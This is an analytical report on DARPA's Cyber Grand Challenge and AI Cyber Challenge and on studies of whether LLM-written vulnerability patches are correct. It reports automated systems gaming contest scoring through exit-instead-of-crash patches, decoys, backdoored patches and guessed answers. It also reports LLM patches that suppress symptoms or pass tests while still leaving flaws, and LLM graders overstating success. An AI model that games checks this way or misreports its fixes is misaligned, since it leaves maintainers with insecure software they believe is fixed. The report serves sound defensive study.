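The worst episode began in round 39, when Mechanical Phish patched one service and the measured performance of all its other patched services collapsed. The system responded by withdrawing every patch, including good ones. In rounds 40 to 42 it earned 3,808 points, while an idle entrant would have earned 8,700. That difference is larger than the final gap between their scores. Team Shellphish considers the collapse a fault in the scoring, since one service should not affect the score of another. Price and colleagues describe similar cases as self-inflicted, because all of a team's services shared one machine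 and a flawed patch that used too much processor time slowed the rest.

Other teams had similar accidents. In round 27, Rubeus earned 744 points, while an entrant that did nothing would have earned 2,800. Computerworld reported that a patch had slowed Rubeus down, which may explain the low score.

Team Shellphish later recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Score | Place |
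|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3 |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2 |
| Patch only after launching its own exploit | 271,506 | 1 |

By this estimate, the team lost 12,613 points by patching, close to the 12,146 that Davidson calculated. The team's hypothetical win is less certain, because its margin over Mayhem is under 1,500 points and the team chose the winning strategy after seeing the results. Team Shellphish calls the exercise a fantasy and notes that Mayhem might have dominated everyone if it had kept running.

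The patches did protect the services. Rivals exploited Mechanical Phish on 12 services, fewer than any other system. Xandra's defences were better still, and Davidson reports that a rival got past them only once, on one service in one round. *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, 2018) also reports that the system placed first in preventing exploits. However, most of this protection covered services that nobody was able to attack.

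### Security without reference attacks

Every service in the final contained a flaw that its author had shown to be exploitable. In 62 of the 82 services, no system exploited any rival. Unpatched copies of those 62 services therefore earned full marks for security in every round, even though they were still vulnerable.

In the qualifying round, the organisers ran the authors' attacks against every patched program as reference attacks. A team scored nothing for a program unless its patch stopped at least one of them, so leaving the original in place earned zero. The organisers dropped these attacks for the final because they expected teams to keep changing their programs, and an attack written for the original would probably fail against a changed version even if the flaw remained.

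Once only rivals' attacks counted, a team's security score depended on how good its rivals were. An unpatched program would have scored 200 a round against weak opponents but 100 against strong ones. Two bugs in Mechanical Phish's exploit generator could raise the security scores of six other teams. Price and colleagues acknowledge that reference attacks might have given teams more reason to defend and shown their patching ability more clearly.

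If a reference attack had succeeded against every unpatched service in every round, the idle entrant would have earned 142,200 points rather than 258,500. Mayhem would also have lost many points unless it had patched more.

But the organisers' worry was justified. Because the attacks in the qualifying round did not change, Shellphish could defend programs with a tool that spread out the contents of memory, sometimes by thousands of bytes, so that an overflow missed its target. The flaw remained, and an attacker who studied the new layout could have adjusted. Team Shellphish writes that this kind of obscurity was extremely effective in that round.

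### Meeting the measure

The organisers spent much of their time looking for strategies that would score well without improving defence. They blocked several, but competitors found others.

The simplest appeared in the qualifying round, where an attack succeeded if it crashed the program. Team Shellphish examined the published patches and found that at least one finalist had replaced crashing instructions with an instruction to exit. A program that exits has not crashed, so the patch counted as a defence. In the library program, the equivalent would be shutting down the room guide whenever the faulty line was about to run, which would protect the password but let any visitor switch the guide off.

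Shellphish used a milder version, which made the program exit only if an instruction was about to touch forbidden memory. Trail of Bits, a security company that entered the qualifying round, did the same. This is a reasonable emergency measure, since an outage is usually better than a takeover, but it leaves the bug in place and lets an attacker stop the service at will.

In the final, some teams planted decoys. One team put a simple, obvious flaw into most of its patched programs. Rivals' analysis tools could reach the flaw, but the program could never reach it on the contest's hardware, so the attacks that several systems built on it were useless. Mechanical Phish's patches contained fake leaks and back doors for the same purpose, along with code to freeze or confuse analysis tools. This code also froze the display the organisers used to show the contest to the audience.

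Several teams went further and put real back doors into their patches. Rivals could download a patched program and install it as their own, which would let the back door's author exploit them. No rival installed one of these patches during the final. Price and colleagues had expected back doors and saw some use in them because they discouraged copying. Outside the contest, however, a back door in a patch would be a serious vulnerability, like the Multics trap door. The scoring could not penalise a back door unless a rival found it.

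The organisers wanted systems to understand a flaw and correct it. They expected the performance measure's penalty for slow programs to discourage generic hardening, which adds the same protective checks throughout a program, even where nothing is wrong. But the services were so small that even a good patch could seem to add a lot of overhead. One extra page of memory, the smallest block a program can request, might reduce a small service's score to zero. The organisers therefore padded each program with an unneeded document and a calculation that read through it.

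Teams discovered the padding in practice sessions, removed it, and used the saved time and memory for generic hardening. Many of the original programs had also been compiled without optimisation, so Mechanical Phish sped them up as it patched them, and its patches often had no net overhead. Many patched services in the final used fewer resources than the originals. Mechanical Phish's team never finished its targeted patching, which would have used knowledge of a particular flaw. Price and colleagues conclude that performance limits alone cannot force systems to make targeted repairs on small programs.

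The rules on attacks also had loopholes. Failed attacks carried no penalty, so some systems attacked constantly, even without an exploit. One submitted random guesses at the secret data, and one guess was correct. At least twice, it replaced a working exploit with a guess. Mayhem sent rivals inputs that crashed a service but could not exploit it, to provoke them into patching and taking the penalty for it. Another team's exploits scored and then kept the victim's processor busy. Price and colleagues thought this could lower the scores of unrelated services on the same machine, but they did not measure whether it did.

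Some of these tricks are closer to good security than others. Decoys and obscurity have legitimate uses against human attackers, and hardening protects against flaws that nobody has found. But the score could not show whether a system had used one of these tricks or actually repaired the flaw.

### The organisers' defence

Price and colleagues maintain that the scoring achieved its main purpose of getting teams to build systems that could patch unfamiliar programs and prove vulnerabilities in them. They defend the penalty for replacing a service as a way to stop teams from constantly changing their programs just to throw off attackers. Team Shellphish, which lost more under that rule than most teams, agrees that the game needed a rule like it, because even a trivial change to a program can break an exploit.

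The organisers first advise their successors to test the scoring rules against imaginary entrants, including one that only attacks, one that only defends and one that does nothing. They had done some of this themselves in a worked example with two teams, where a perfect defender facing an inactive rival would score the same by doing nothing. This follows from the scoring formula, but its importance depended on how rarely the finalists would exploit one another, which nobody knew beforehand.

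The organisers did not publish exactly how they measured performance, so that nobody could tune a system to the measurement. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes how this affected the company's entry. Its system found bugs in 65 of the 131 qualifying programs, the second-highest total, and patched 94, of which 56 kept all their functions. The team's own tests suggested that the patches used too much memory and little processor time, so it reduced memory use by accepting more processor time. In the official measurement the reverse was true, with a median processor overhead of 76 percent. The company had expected a score of about 106, enough for second place, but it received 21.36, came ninth and missed the final.

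Price and colleagues now recommend telling competitors what the organisers will measure. Secrecy had misled honest entrants and had not stopped teams from finding the padding.

They also advise making measurements repeatable, which proved difficult. No team could have patched a service in its first round, so every team should have had the same availability in that round. Team Shellphish found that the teams' average availability instead ranged from 0.9824 to 0.9985. That difference of 1.6 percentage points is larger than the gap between third and fourth place. It was too small to threaten Mayhem's win, but it makes the order of the other systems doubtful.

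The achievement was still considerable. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the final "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible. Davidson reports that systems found and patched imitations of well-known vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed and the Slammer flaw, in under five minutes. The real Heartbleed had gone unnoticed for more than two years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* adds that the systems also fixed flaws that the programs' authors had not intended.

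The contest produced weak evidence against Schell's warning that repairs introduce new holes. Price and colleagues found no case in which one team exploited a vulnerability that another team's patch had accidentally introduced, but few systems may have looked for one. Mechanical Phish analyzed rivals' patches only briefly because its builders feared the traps inside them, and they knew of no team that had dared to do more.

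### Against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the annual Capture the Flag tournament at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference. The organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that a machine could take part. Walker predicted that any result except last place would be "shocking", and Mayhem came last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, a group from Carnegie Mellon whom Brumley advised.

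Brumley calls Mayhem competitive because it was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. The narrow final gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because an idle entrant had earned 96 percent of the winner's score under the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula. Brumley's comparison of particular skills is more informative. During the tournament, the Carnegie Mellon players suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem built an exploit in a fraction of a second by tracking conditions too complicated for a person to follow. People were better at sensing where to look, and they could invent kinds of attack that nobody had programmed into the machine.

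Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both events, and it ran Mechanical Phish alongside its human players. The system used the inputs people gave each program as starting points for its own search. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, this led it to vulnerabilities deep inside programs that it could not have reached alone. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine working from human input.

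## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge was DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems, run with the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H. Systems searched for flaws in open-source software that people rely on, such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, instead of the invented programs used in 2016. They worked from source code in C and Java and could use large language models, which the 2016 entrants did not have.

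Each system also worked on its own copy of the code and no longer attacked the others. A crash was enough to prove a flaw, so the new contest, unlike the 2016 final, did not test exploitation.

A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system for another year, according to Trail of Bits (2025). The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, lasted about 143 hours and allowed no human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final, came second.

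Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis of the contest in *SoK*. They had access to the organisers' records and the source code of all seven systems. The group includes members of three finalist teams, one of which won, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, so they know the systems well but are not neutral.

### Planted flaws in real projects

The final had 53 challenges, of which 48 counted towards the score. Those 48 came from 24 projects, 14 in C and ten in Java, ranging from 16,000 lines of code to Wireshark's 4.9 million. In 16 of the challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the project, and a system had 12 hours to search. In the other 32, a system received a change to the code, as if a contributor had just submitted it, and had six hours to find the flaws that the change introduced or exposed.

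The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. C programmers must manage memory themselves, so many flaws in C code are overflows like the ones Mayhem exploited. Java automatically checks every read of a list, and its flaws more often involve misuse of a powerful function, such as one that opens files or runs commands. Most of the planted flaws were new imitations of old ones, because genuine old flaws might have appeared in a language model's training data. The rules also barred systems from comparing a challenge with the project's public version to find the organisers' changes. Some challenges contained no planted flaws, but systems could still earn points on them by finding real ones.

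Each scored project came with one or more harnesses, small programs that pass generated data to some part of the project. For the library program, a harness might pass numbers directly to the function that looks up a room, so a fuzzer doesn't have to simulate a visitor typing. The harnesses followed the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software. Systems could also build each project with sanitizers, checks that crash a program as soon as it does something forbidden, even if it would otherwise keep running.

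DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash", so finding any other kind of flaw earned no points, however dangerous it was.

### How the points worked

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Pairing a proof with the patch that fixed it added half their combined value, since a maintainer who receives a matched pair has less to sort out. An incorrect pair lost the same amount. The organisers also sent 13 warnings like those code-checking tools produce, five of them false, and a system earned up to 1 point for judging a warning correctly.

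The value of a proof, patch or judgment fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each system's total for a challenge by an accuracy factor:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's submissions for that challenge that were correct. The table shows what a system would earn from a challenge if it submitted nothing else.

| Submissions for one flaw | Sent at once | Sent at the deadline |
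|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 2 | 1 |
| Correct patch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct proof and patch, paired | 12 | 6 |
| Correct proof paired with a patch that fixes nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The accuracy factor was lenient towards occasional mistakes. A system that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost none of its score, one that was right half the time lost 6 percent, and one that was right a quarter of the time lost 32 percent. This let teams experiment but penalised them for submitting large numbers of guesses, which the 2016 rules had allowed.

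An entrant that did nothing in the AI Cyber Challenge would have scored zero, whereas in 2016 it would have come third. Patching no longer took a service down, so a system lost nothing by repairing a flaw that nobody else had found. The organisers brought back reference attacks, which they had dropped from the 2016 final. A patch had to stop every known proof of the flaw it addressed, including proofs from the organisers and all seven teams. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for repairing a flaw only after proving the flaw itself, which held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery. The organisers removed that condition for the final.

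Several rules addressed tricks like those of 2016. DARPA prohibited patches that hide a problem instead of solving it. If a program frees the same memory twice, for example, a team could not fix it by removing every instruction that frees memory. DARPA also prohibited patches that help a program avoid the sanitizers. A formula cannot easily detect such patches, so the organisers reserved the right to audit submissions and disqualify teams.

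### Language models beside fuzzers

All seven systems still relied on fuzzing. Symbolic execution had largely disappeared, and only the winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, combined it with a fuzzer. Language models had taken over much of symbolic execution's role of finding inputs that random changes would almost never produce.

The models helped in two ways. Six teams used them to write starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually by having them write a short program that generated the input. Five teams also built agents that read the code and tried to write a crashing input directly. Three of those teams used one agent to look for an input that reached the suspicious code and another to alter that input until the code failed. Even an unsuccessful attempt could be useful, because a fuzzer might turn a near miss into a crash.

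The systems all repaired flaws in much the same way. A model read the crash report and the surrounding code and proposed a change. The system then rebuilt the program, reran the input that had caused the crash, and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model received the error and tried again. Three systems would also submit some patches for suspected flaws they had not managed to trigger.

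The teams differed in how much they left to the models. Trail of Bits divided the work into small, fixed steps and avoided the most powerful reasoning models. Theori let its agents direct most of their own work. Team Atlanta ran eight different patching agents so that if one failed, another could succeed. All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, a small academic team, had AI write more than 90 percent of its system's code.

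### Counting the flaws

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin. The scores and spending in this table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of accepted proofs and patches are calculated from the totals and accuracy rates they report.

| Team | Score | Accepted proofs | Accepted patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
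| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

Carney, the contest's programme manager, presented the overall results in August 2025 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Together, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). The organisers later determined that they had planted 63 flaws, not 70, which raised the rates to 86 and 68 percent.

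DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected figures but incorrectly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws the systems identified. It is a share of all 63 flaws. The systems patched 80 percent of the 54 they identified.

In the semifinal, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Part of the improvement probably came from changes in the contest, since teams in the final had larger budgets, could practise in three unscored rounds and worked with the standard OSS-Fuzz format throughout.

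The 86 percent figure also combines the results of seven systems. The best single system, Team Atlanta's, had 43 proofs accepted, some perhaps for real flaws rather than planted ones, so it found at most 68 percent of the planted flaws. A maintainer who ran only that system would have missed at least 20 of them.

The count of real flaws, those nobody planted, has grown over time. DARPA's announcement lists 18, six in C and 12 in Java, including one that the project's maintainers had found and patched in parallel. The systems had supplied patches for 11, none of them for flaws in C, according to CyberScoop. According to Carney's slides, more information would follow once the maintainers had received the reports. Zhang and colleagues later used the contest's database to count 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

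The highest figure comes from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which coordinated the reports to maintainers. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the teams found 27 candidate issues and engineers reproduced them all. But some did not count as security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tell users to expect any kind of error when opening a file, so they do not treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Maintainers had fixed other issues before the engineers reproduced them, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one.

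The rise from 18 to 25 probably reflects the months of checking in between. Nobody has published a flaw-by-flaw comparison that would explain the difference between 25 and 27. Woeste names only six affected projects, so the longer list may not be the 25 flaws plus two more.

A success rate can be calculated only for the planted flaws, because nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained. The organisers had made sure that a supplied harness could reach each planted flaw and that triggering it caused a detectable failure, so maintainers cannot use that rate to estimate what share of their own flaws a system would find.

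### Forty-five minutes and $152

The systems submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours in the semifinal. The average leaves out flaws that a system never repaired. It also excludes the time for the human review that followed and for installing the patch on people's machines.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is misleading because a "task" was much smaller than finding and fixing a flaw. Carney counts every successful proof, patch, judgment of a warning or pairing as a task, so a system that proved a flaw, patched it and paired the proof with the patch counted as completing three tasks.

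The $152 figure also seems to include repeated work. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at that price. But the accuracy rates in the 2026 study imply only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, or roughly $830 each. Duplicate proofs could account for most of the difference, since Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

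Cost per accepted patch is a more useful measure. Dividing each team's total spending by its number of accepted patches gives about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures include searching and failed attempts, but not the labour of building the systems or the prize money that supported it. They are still low for finding and fixing a flaw in an unfamiliar project.

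Higher-ranked teams spent more on language models, except in one pair of teams with adjacent ranks. This is poor evidence that a larger budget produces better results, because a system spends more the longer it keeps running. No team spent its full budget.

### Staying online

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Team Atlanta's system scored in all of them. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but their scores stopped rising after the third and fourth phases.

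Wireshark probably caused both failures. It had 47 harnesses, and one compiled harness could take up more than 20 gigabytes. Building them all required about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Theori's system also seems to have continued working on challenges from the first phase during the third. The study presents these only as likely explanations, because the teams chose which records to send the organisers. Trail of Bits and Theori each used less than a quarter of their computing budgets, which is consistent with these explanations, though both had also designed economical systems.

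Other systems kept running but lost points to mistakes that had little to do with security. 42-b3yond-6ug's system had almost as many proofs accepted as the winner's, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches and came sixth. Shellphish, the group behind Mechanical Phish, set its language model budget incorrectly and spent only $2,900 of the $50,000. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on the machine that distributed its work and never recovered. Even Team Atlanta's winning system failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI, which contained seven planted flaws.

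A system that stopped running earned no further points, unlike Mayhem in 2016, which kept scoring after it stopped. It also missed some of the easiest flaws, because Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks all appeared in the third phase or later. The organisers had made most of the 21 flaws in these projects easy to find because they wanted the projects to test repair and the sorting of duplicates.

Team Atlanta had planned for failures. *PatchIsland* (2026), the team's account of its patching system, warns that a fault in any part can stop the whole system. Running eight patching agents gave the system alternatives when one got stuck, but it required more money and engineering than most teams had.

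Without accuracy penalties, Theori would have finished second. It lost 16.3 points, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which methods find or repair flaws best. A high score shows that a design worked, but a low score may be due to a fault such as a full disk. But reliability matters as much as skill when such a system is used for assurance, because a system that has silently stopped searching reports no new flaws, just like one that has searched thoroughly and found none.

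### What fuzzing could find alone

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested how difficult the planted flaws were by running ordinary fuzzers on them, without language models. They ran the experiment three times, giving each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours each time. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws across the three runs.

The test favoured fuzzing in one respect, because the researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses they knew could reach a flaw, while the contest's systems had to divide their effort among 301 harnesses. But a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more flaws.

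| | Planted | Fuzzing alone found | Only the contest's systems found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. The systems found 54 flaws in total, so they all missed two flaws that plain fuzzing found in the laboratory.

Fuzzing did badly on the Java challenges partly because their harnesses took structured documents as input, and random changes usually make such documents invalid. Fuzzing is also poorly suited to finding flaws that make a program hang or run out of memory, which were more common in the Java challenges.

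The 22 flaws that only the contest's systems found are the best evidence of what language models added. Fifteen of them were in challenges that gave the system a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Others required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or an input that triggered the flaw only after the program decompressed or decoded it. In 2014, a symbolic execution tool would have tried to turn such conditions into a formula, whereas a language model could read the code that handled the format and write a program to produce a suitable file.

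The evidence that the language models were responsible for the systems' success is indirect, since nobody has rerun the systems without them. But three teams that searched mostly with basic fuzzing and language models each found several flaws that fuzzing had missed. In the challenges that supplied a code change, neither of the two systems with traditional tools for steering a fuzzer towards changed code found a flaw that every other system missed.

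Both approaches failed on two flaws in curl. To reach them, an input had to pass through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, and the models made small errors that accumulated from one step to the next. A model that ran a program to do the arithmetic might have succeeded. The systems used models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the study describes a jump in such abilities by early 2026.

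They also tested simple patching agents in the laboratory and concluded that a system reliably combining basic fuzzing with basic patching would have finished in the top three. This is an estimate, since nobody entered such a system and many of the failures in the final came from connecting the parts. Still, it supports their view that the contest rewarded covering many real projects more than solving very hard problems.

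### What the harnesses left out

Supplying harnesses removed one of the hardest parts of testing real software. Otherwise, someone has to decide which parts of a project an attacker could reach, set those parts up as they would be in ordinary use, and write a program that feeds them data. A harness for the library program's room lookup would never test its staff menu, so no amount of fuzzing through that harness could provide evidence about the menu.

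Coverage varied widely between projects. The network library mongoose had one harness for 364,000 lines of code, while nDPI, which classifies network traffic, had 55 for 136,000. The final included five challenges without harnesses, but the organisers did not score them. They also released SHERPA, a separate tool that generates harnesses automatically.

The second restriction was the oracle. Sanitizers detect many kinds of failure besides ordinary crashes, and the planted flaws included ways to run forbidden commands or reach files outside a permitted folder. But sanitizers cannot detect a medical program showing one patient's records to another, because they have no description of who may see which record. The Apache POI reports show the opposite problem, where the oracle flagged behaviour the maintainers considered acceptable.

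The organisers also provided working instructions for building each project. Many real projects have unusual build systems, and small departures from the standard format caused trouble even in the contest. One project replaced the systems' own fuzzing tool with a different version. In another, a flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems ran it only once and discarded a valid proof when it didn't cause a crash.

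### Flaws behind other flaws

The remaining Java flaws that neither fuzzing nor the contest's systems found were in pdfbox, a library for reading PDF files. The organisers had planted six flaws behind a single harness that extracted text from a document. Four made the program hang, and two made it run out of memory.

When a program hangs, it is hard to tell which instruction is at fault. Systems avoided duplicate submissions by grouping failures that looked alike. Because different hangs looked almost identical, a system could mistake a new flaw for one it had already reported.

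The shallowest flaw also blocked the search for others. Once a fuzzer had found an input that triggered it, further inputs kept causing the same hang, and each hang held up the fuzzer until a time limit expired. The fuzzer had little chance to explore the code beyond this flaw, where there were at least two more.

A person who found a flaw would temporarily disable the faulty code and keep searching. An attack-and-patch system should do the same automatically by patching the first flaw and then searching the patched program. None of the seven systems in the final did this, although all of them could write patches. They handled discovery and repair as separate streams of submissions, and the scoring did little to reward searching a patched program for more flaws.

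The pdfbox case is a reason to put less weight on a falling rate of discovery as evidence that few flaws remain. If a search keeps finding the same failure, its operators may conclude that little else is wrong when the first flaw is hiding several others. They can check by fixing the known flaw and searching again with the same effort.

### Patches without an adversary

The organisers ran each patch against the proofs that they and the teams had already produced for the same flaw. Those proofs could expose a patch that blocked only one route to the flaw, but their creators had written them for the original code. No team studied a rival's patch to find a way around it or a new flaw inside it. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by the maintainer of curl, describes competitors as trying to poke holes in one another's patches, but the rules provided for this weaker test.

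The systems did little testing of their own patches. Shellphish's system fuzzed a patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. The system from the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain fuzzed for 25 seconds, and only when it had no proof of the flaw. The organisers tested each patch separately on the original code, so they never checked whether a system's patches worked together. After the round, people reviewed the patches and rejected some that had passed every automatic check.

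## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The people who rejected those patches had a harder task than confirming a crash. One crash proves that a program has a flaw, but a patch is right only if the patched program behaves properly on every input, and tests can try only some inputs.

Suppose someone patches the library program so that it rejects every number above 9. Typing 12 or 5,000 no longer does harm. If the ordinary tests cover only the first five rooms, the patch passes those too, and nobody notices the mistake until a visitor asks for room 10.

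*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls checks that replay inputs complete but not sound. A correct patch will pass them, but a wrong one may pass too, because the flaw can remain reachable along a path that none of the replayed inputs takes. Schell complained that a defender must close every hole. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 tasks in which AI agents audit and repair code, adds that the repairs must not break the software.

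### Plausible patches before language models

Early automatic program repair systems altered faulty code until it passed a set of tests. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches reported for several of these systems and found that most were incorrect. Many amounted to deleting the feature that failed.

The problem persisted after those systems. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) compared repair tools and found that those relying on program analysis produced 20 to 27 plausible patches, of which 15 to 22 were incorrect. The paper also describes a wrong patch for a flaw that let a number grow too large for the space reserved for it. The patch checked whether a pointer was empty but not whether the number was too large, yet it stopped the only available proof of vulnerability.

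Researchers responded by reading the patches. In *DynaFix* (2025), for example, two authors independently compared every patch that passed the tests with the developer's own, then discussed any disagreements. This works when there are few patches. According to Meta (2025), an early Google system that used language models fixed 15 percent of the crashes in a private collection. By 2026 the best agents could stop more than 90 percent of the crashes in some collections, which left far more patches to read.

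### Reading what passed in the AI Cyber Challenge

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues measured how many plausible patches were wrong. They gave two patching agents the 63 planted flaws, each with a proof of vulnerability and the crash report. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialised in security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, and each ran three times on every flaw.

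A patch first had to build, stop the proof and pass the project's functional tests. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that had passed. They found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches were wrong (37.7 percent), as were 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6 percent). MultiRetrieval led by 57 patches to 53 on the automatic checks alone, but Claude Code led by 33 to 31 when counting only correct patches.

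Those last two numbers are also the study's counts of flaws that each agent patched correctly in at least one of its three runs. The totals of 53 and 57 therefore seem to count flaws, not separate patches. Running either agent only once would probably produce fewer correct repairs.

The reviewers found five kinds of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Symptom suppressed | To stop a program from hanging, the patch limited how many times a loop could run and left the mistake that made the loop endless. |
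| Incomplete fix | The patch protected an XML reader against documents that pull in outside files but omitted a critical security setting. |
| Changed behaviour | The patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along edges. |
| New bug | The patch removed an instruction that freed memory, so the program leaked memory. |
| Missing domain knowledge | The patch trusted the length that a network packet reported for itself, not the length the program had verified. |

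The functional tests missed the wrong colours because none of them checked colour. The loop limit is harder to catch because the hang was the only sign of trouble, and the patch removed the hang.

The agents did best when the crash report directly identified the cause and the repair followed a familiar pattern, such as adding a missing length check. Some planted flaws were back doors containing the word "flag", which an agent only had to delete. Error rates could be higher for flaws that require more understanding of the project, but newer models do better. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the exercise on the same 63 flaws early in 2026. The best setups repaired about 45 of them correctly, and about 80 percent of their plausible patches were right, up from about 62 percent for Claude Code the year before. Team Atlanta builds such agents, but it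 used the earlier study's evaluation method.

The finalists' own patches were filtered differently, because each system decided which ones to submit. Shellphish's accuracy was 100 percent, Team Atlanta's 83.8, Trail of Bits' 79.2, Theori's 31.7 and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain's 23.3. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating these figures as measures of repair skill. The two low figures come mostly from bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

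They are equally cautious about Shellphish's perfect record, which they attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to which challenges the system happened to patch. The record also covers only 11 patches. A system that was right three times out of four would get all 11 right about 4 percent of the time.

Wrong patches also caused most of the errors in matching patches to proofs. Eight of the 99 bundles the teams submitted were incorrect, seven of them because the patch had failed. Still, the finalists' systems correctly repaired 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent had repaired correctly, including several where the agents' patches had been incomplete or had changed the program's behaviour.

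### Six difficult vulnerabilities

The contest's flaws were mostly synthetic, and many were easy to repair. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (August 2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six difficult, real vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each official repair had changed several files, functions or paths through the code. All six vulnerabilities had become public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the repairs in training.

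The team gave the models one attempt at a patch in some runs, let them test the patch and try again in others, and let them explore freely in the rest. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which imitated developers with different styles and levels of knowledge. Some prompts gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong repair. With 20 runs for each of the 27 combinations of working method and prompt, each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, for 6,480 in total.

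The study counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for 6,080 patches, leaving out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official repair:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
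|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The team had expected a success rate above 67 percent. More than a third of the patches that did close the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, attackers could send text to a component that would run it as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the text before it reached the component. A different string might get past that filter, so a sound repair would replace the component with a restricted one.

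The 26 percent average success rate comes from thousands of patches for only six vulnerabilities, and success rates varied widely among them. We would learn little about other vulnerabilities from more attempts on the same six. The average also depends on how many of the prompts were misleading, which the team decided. According to 1Password, success was 31 percent with carefully checked information and 15 percent with wrong information about the cause or the repair.

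flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique that quotes the original paper at length, gives 65.0 percent for correct guidance and 15.2 percent for wrong guidance. The two sources may be counting different groups of prompts, or the company's revision of the paper in October may have changed the figure. The disagreement matters, because a maintainer who understands a vulnerability would care about the success rate with good information. Both sources agree that wrong guidance does serious damage.

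The grading is a more basic weakness. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and the study averaged the grades. According to flyingpenguin, these grades matched the team's human review only 65.9 percent of the time. In the Linux case, 248 of 783 patches repeated a mistake from the kernel maintainers' first repair, which the maintainers soon corrected. The graders had been given that first repair as the reference answer, and they caught the mistake in only 24 patches. Missed mistakes like these inflate the reported success rate, while the misleading prompts make it lower than a well-informed user should expect.

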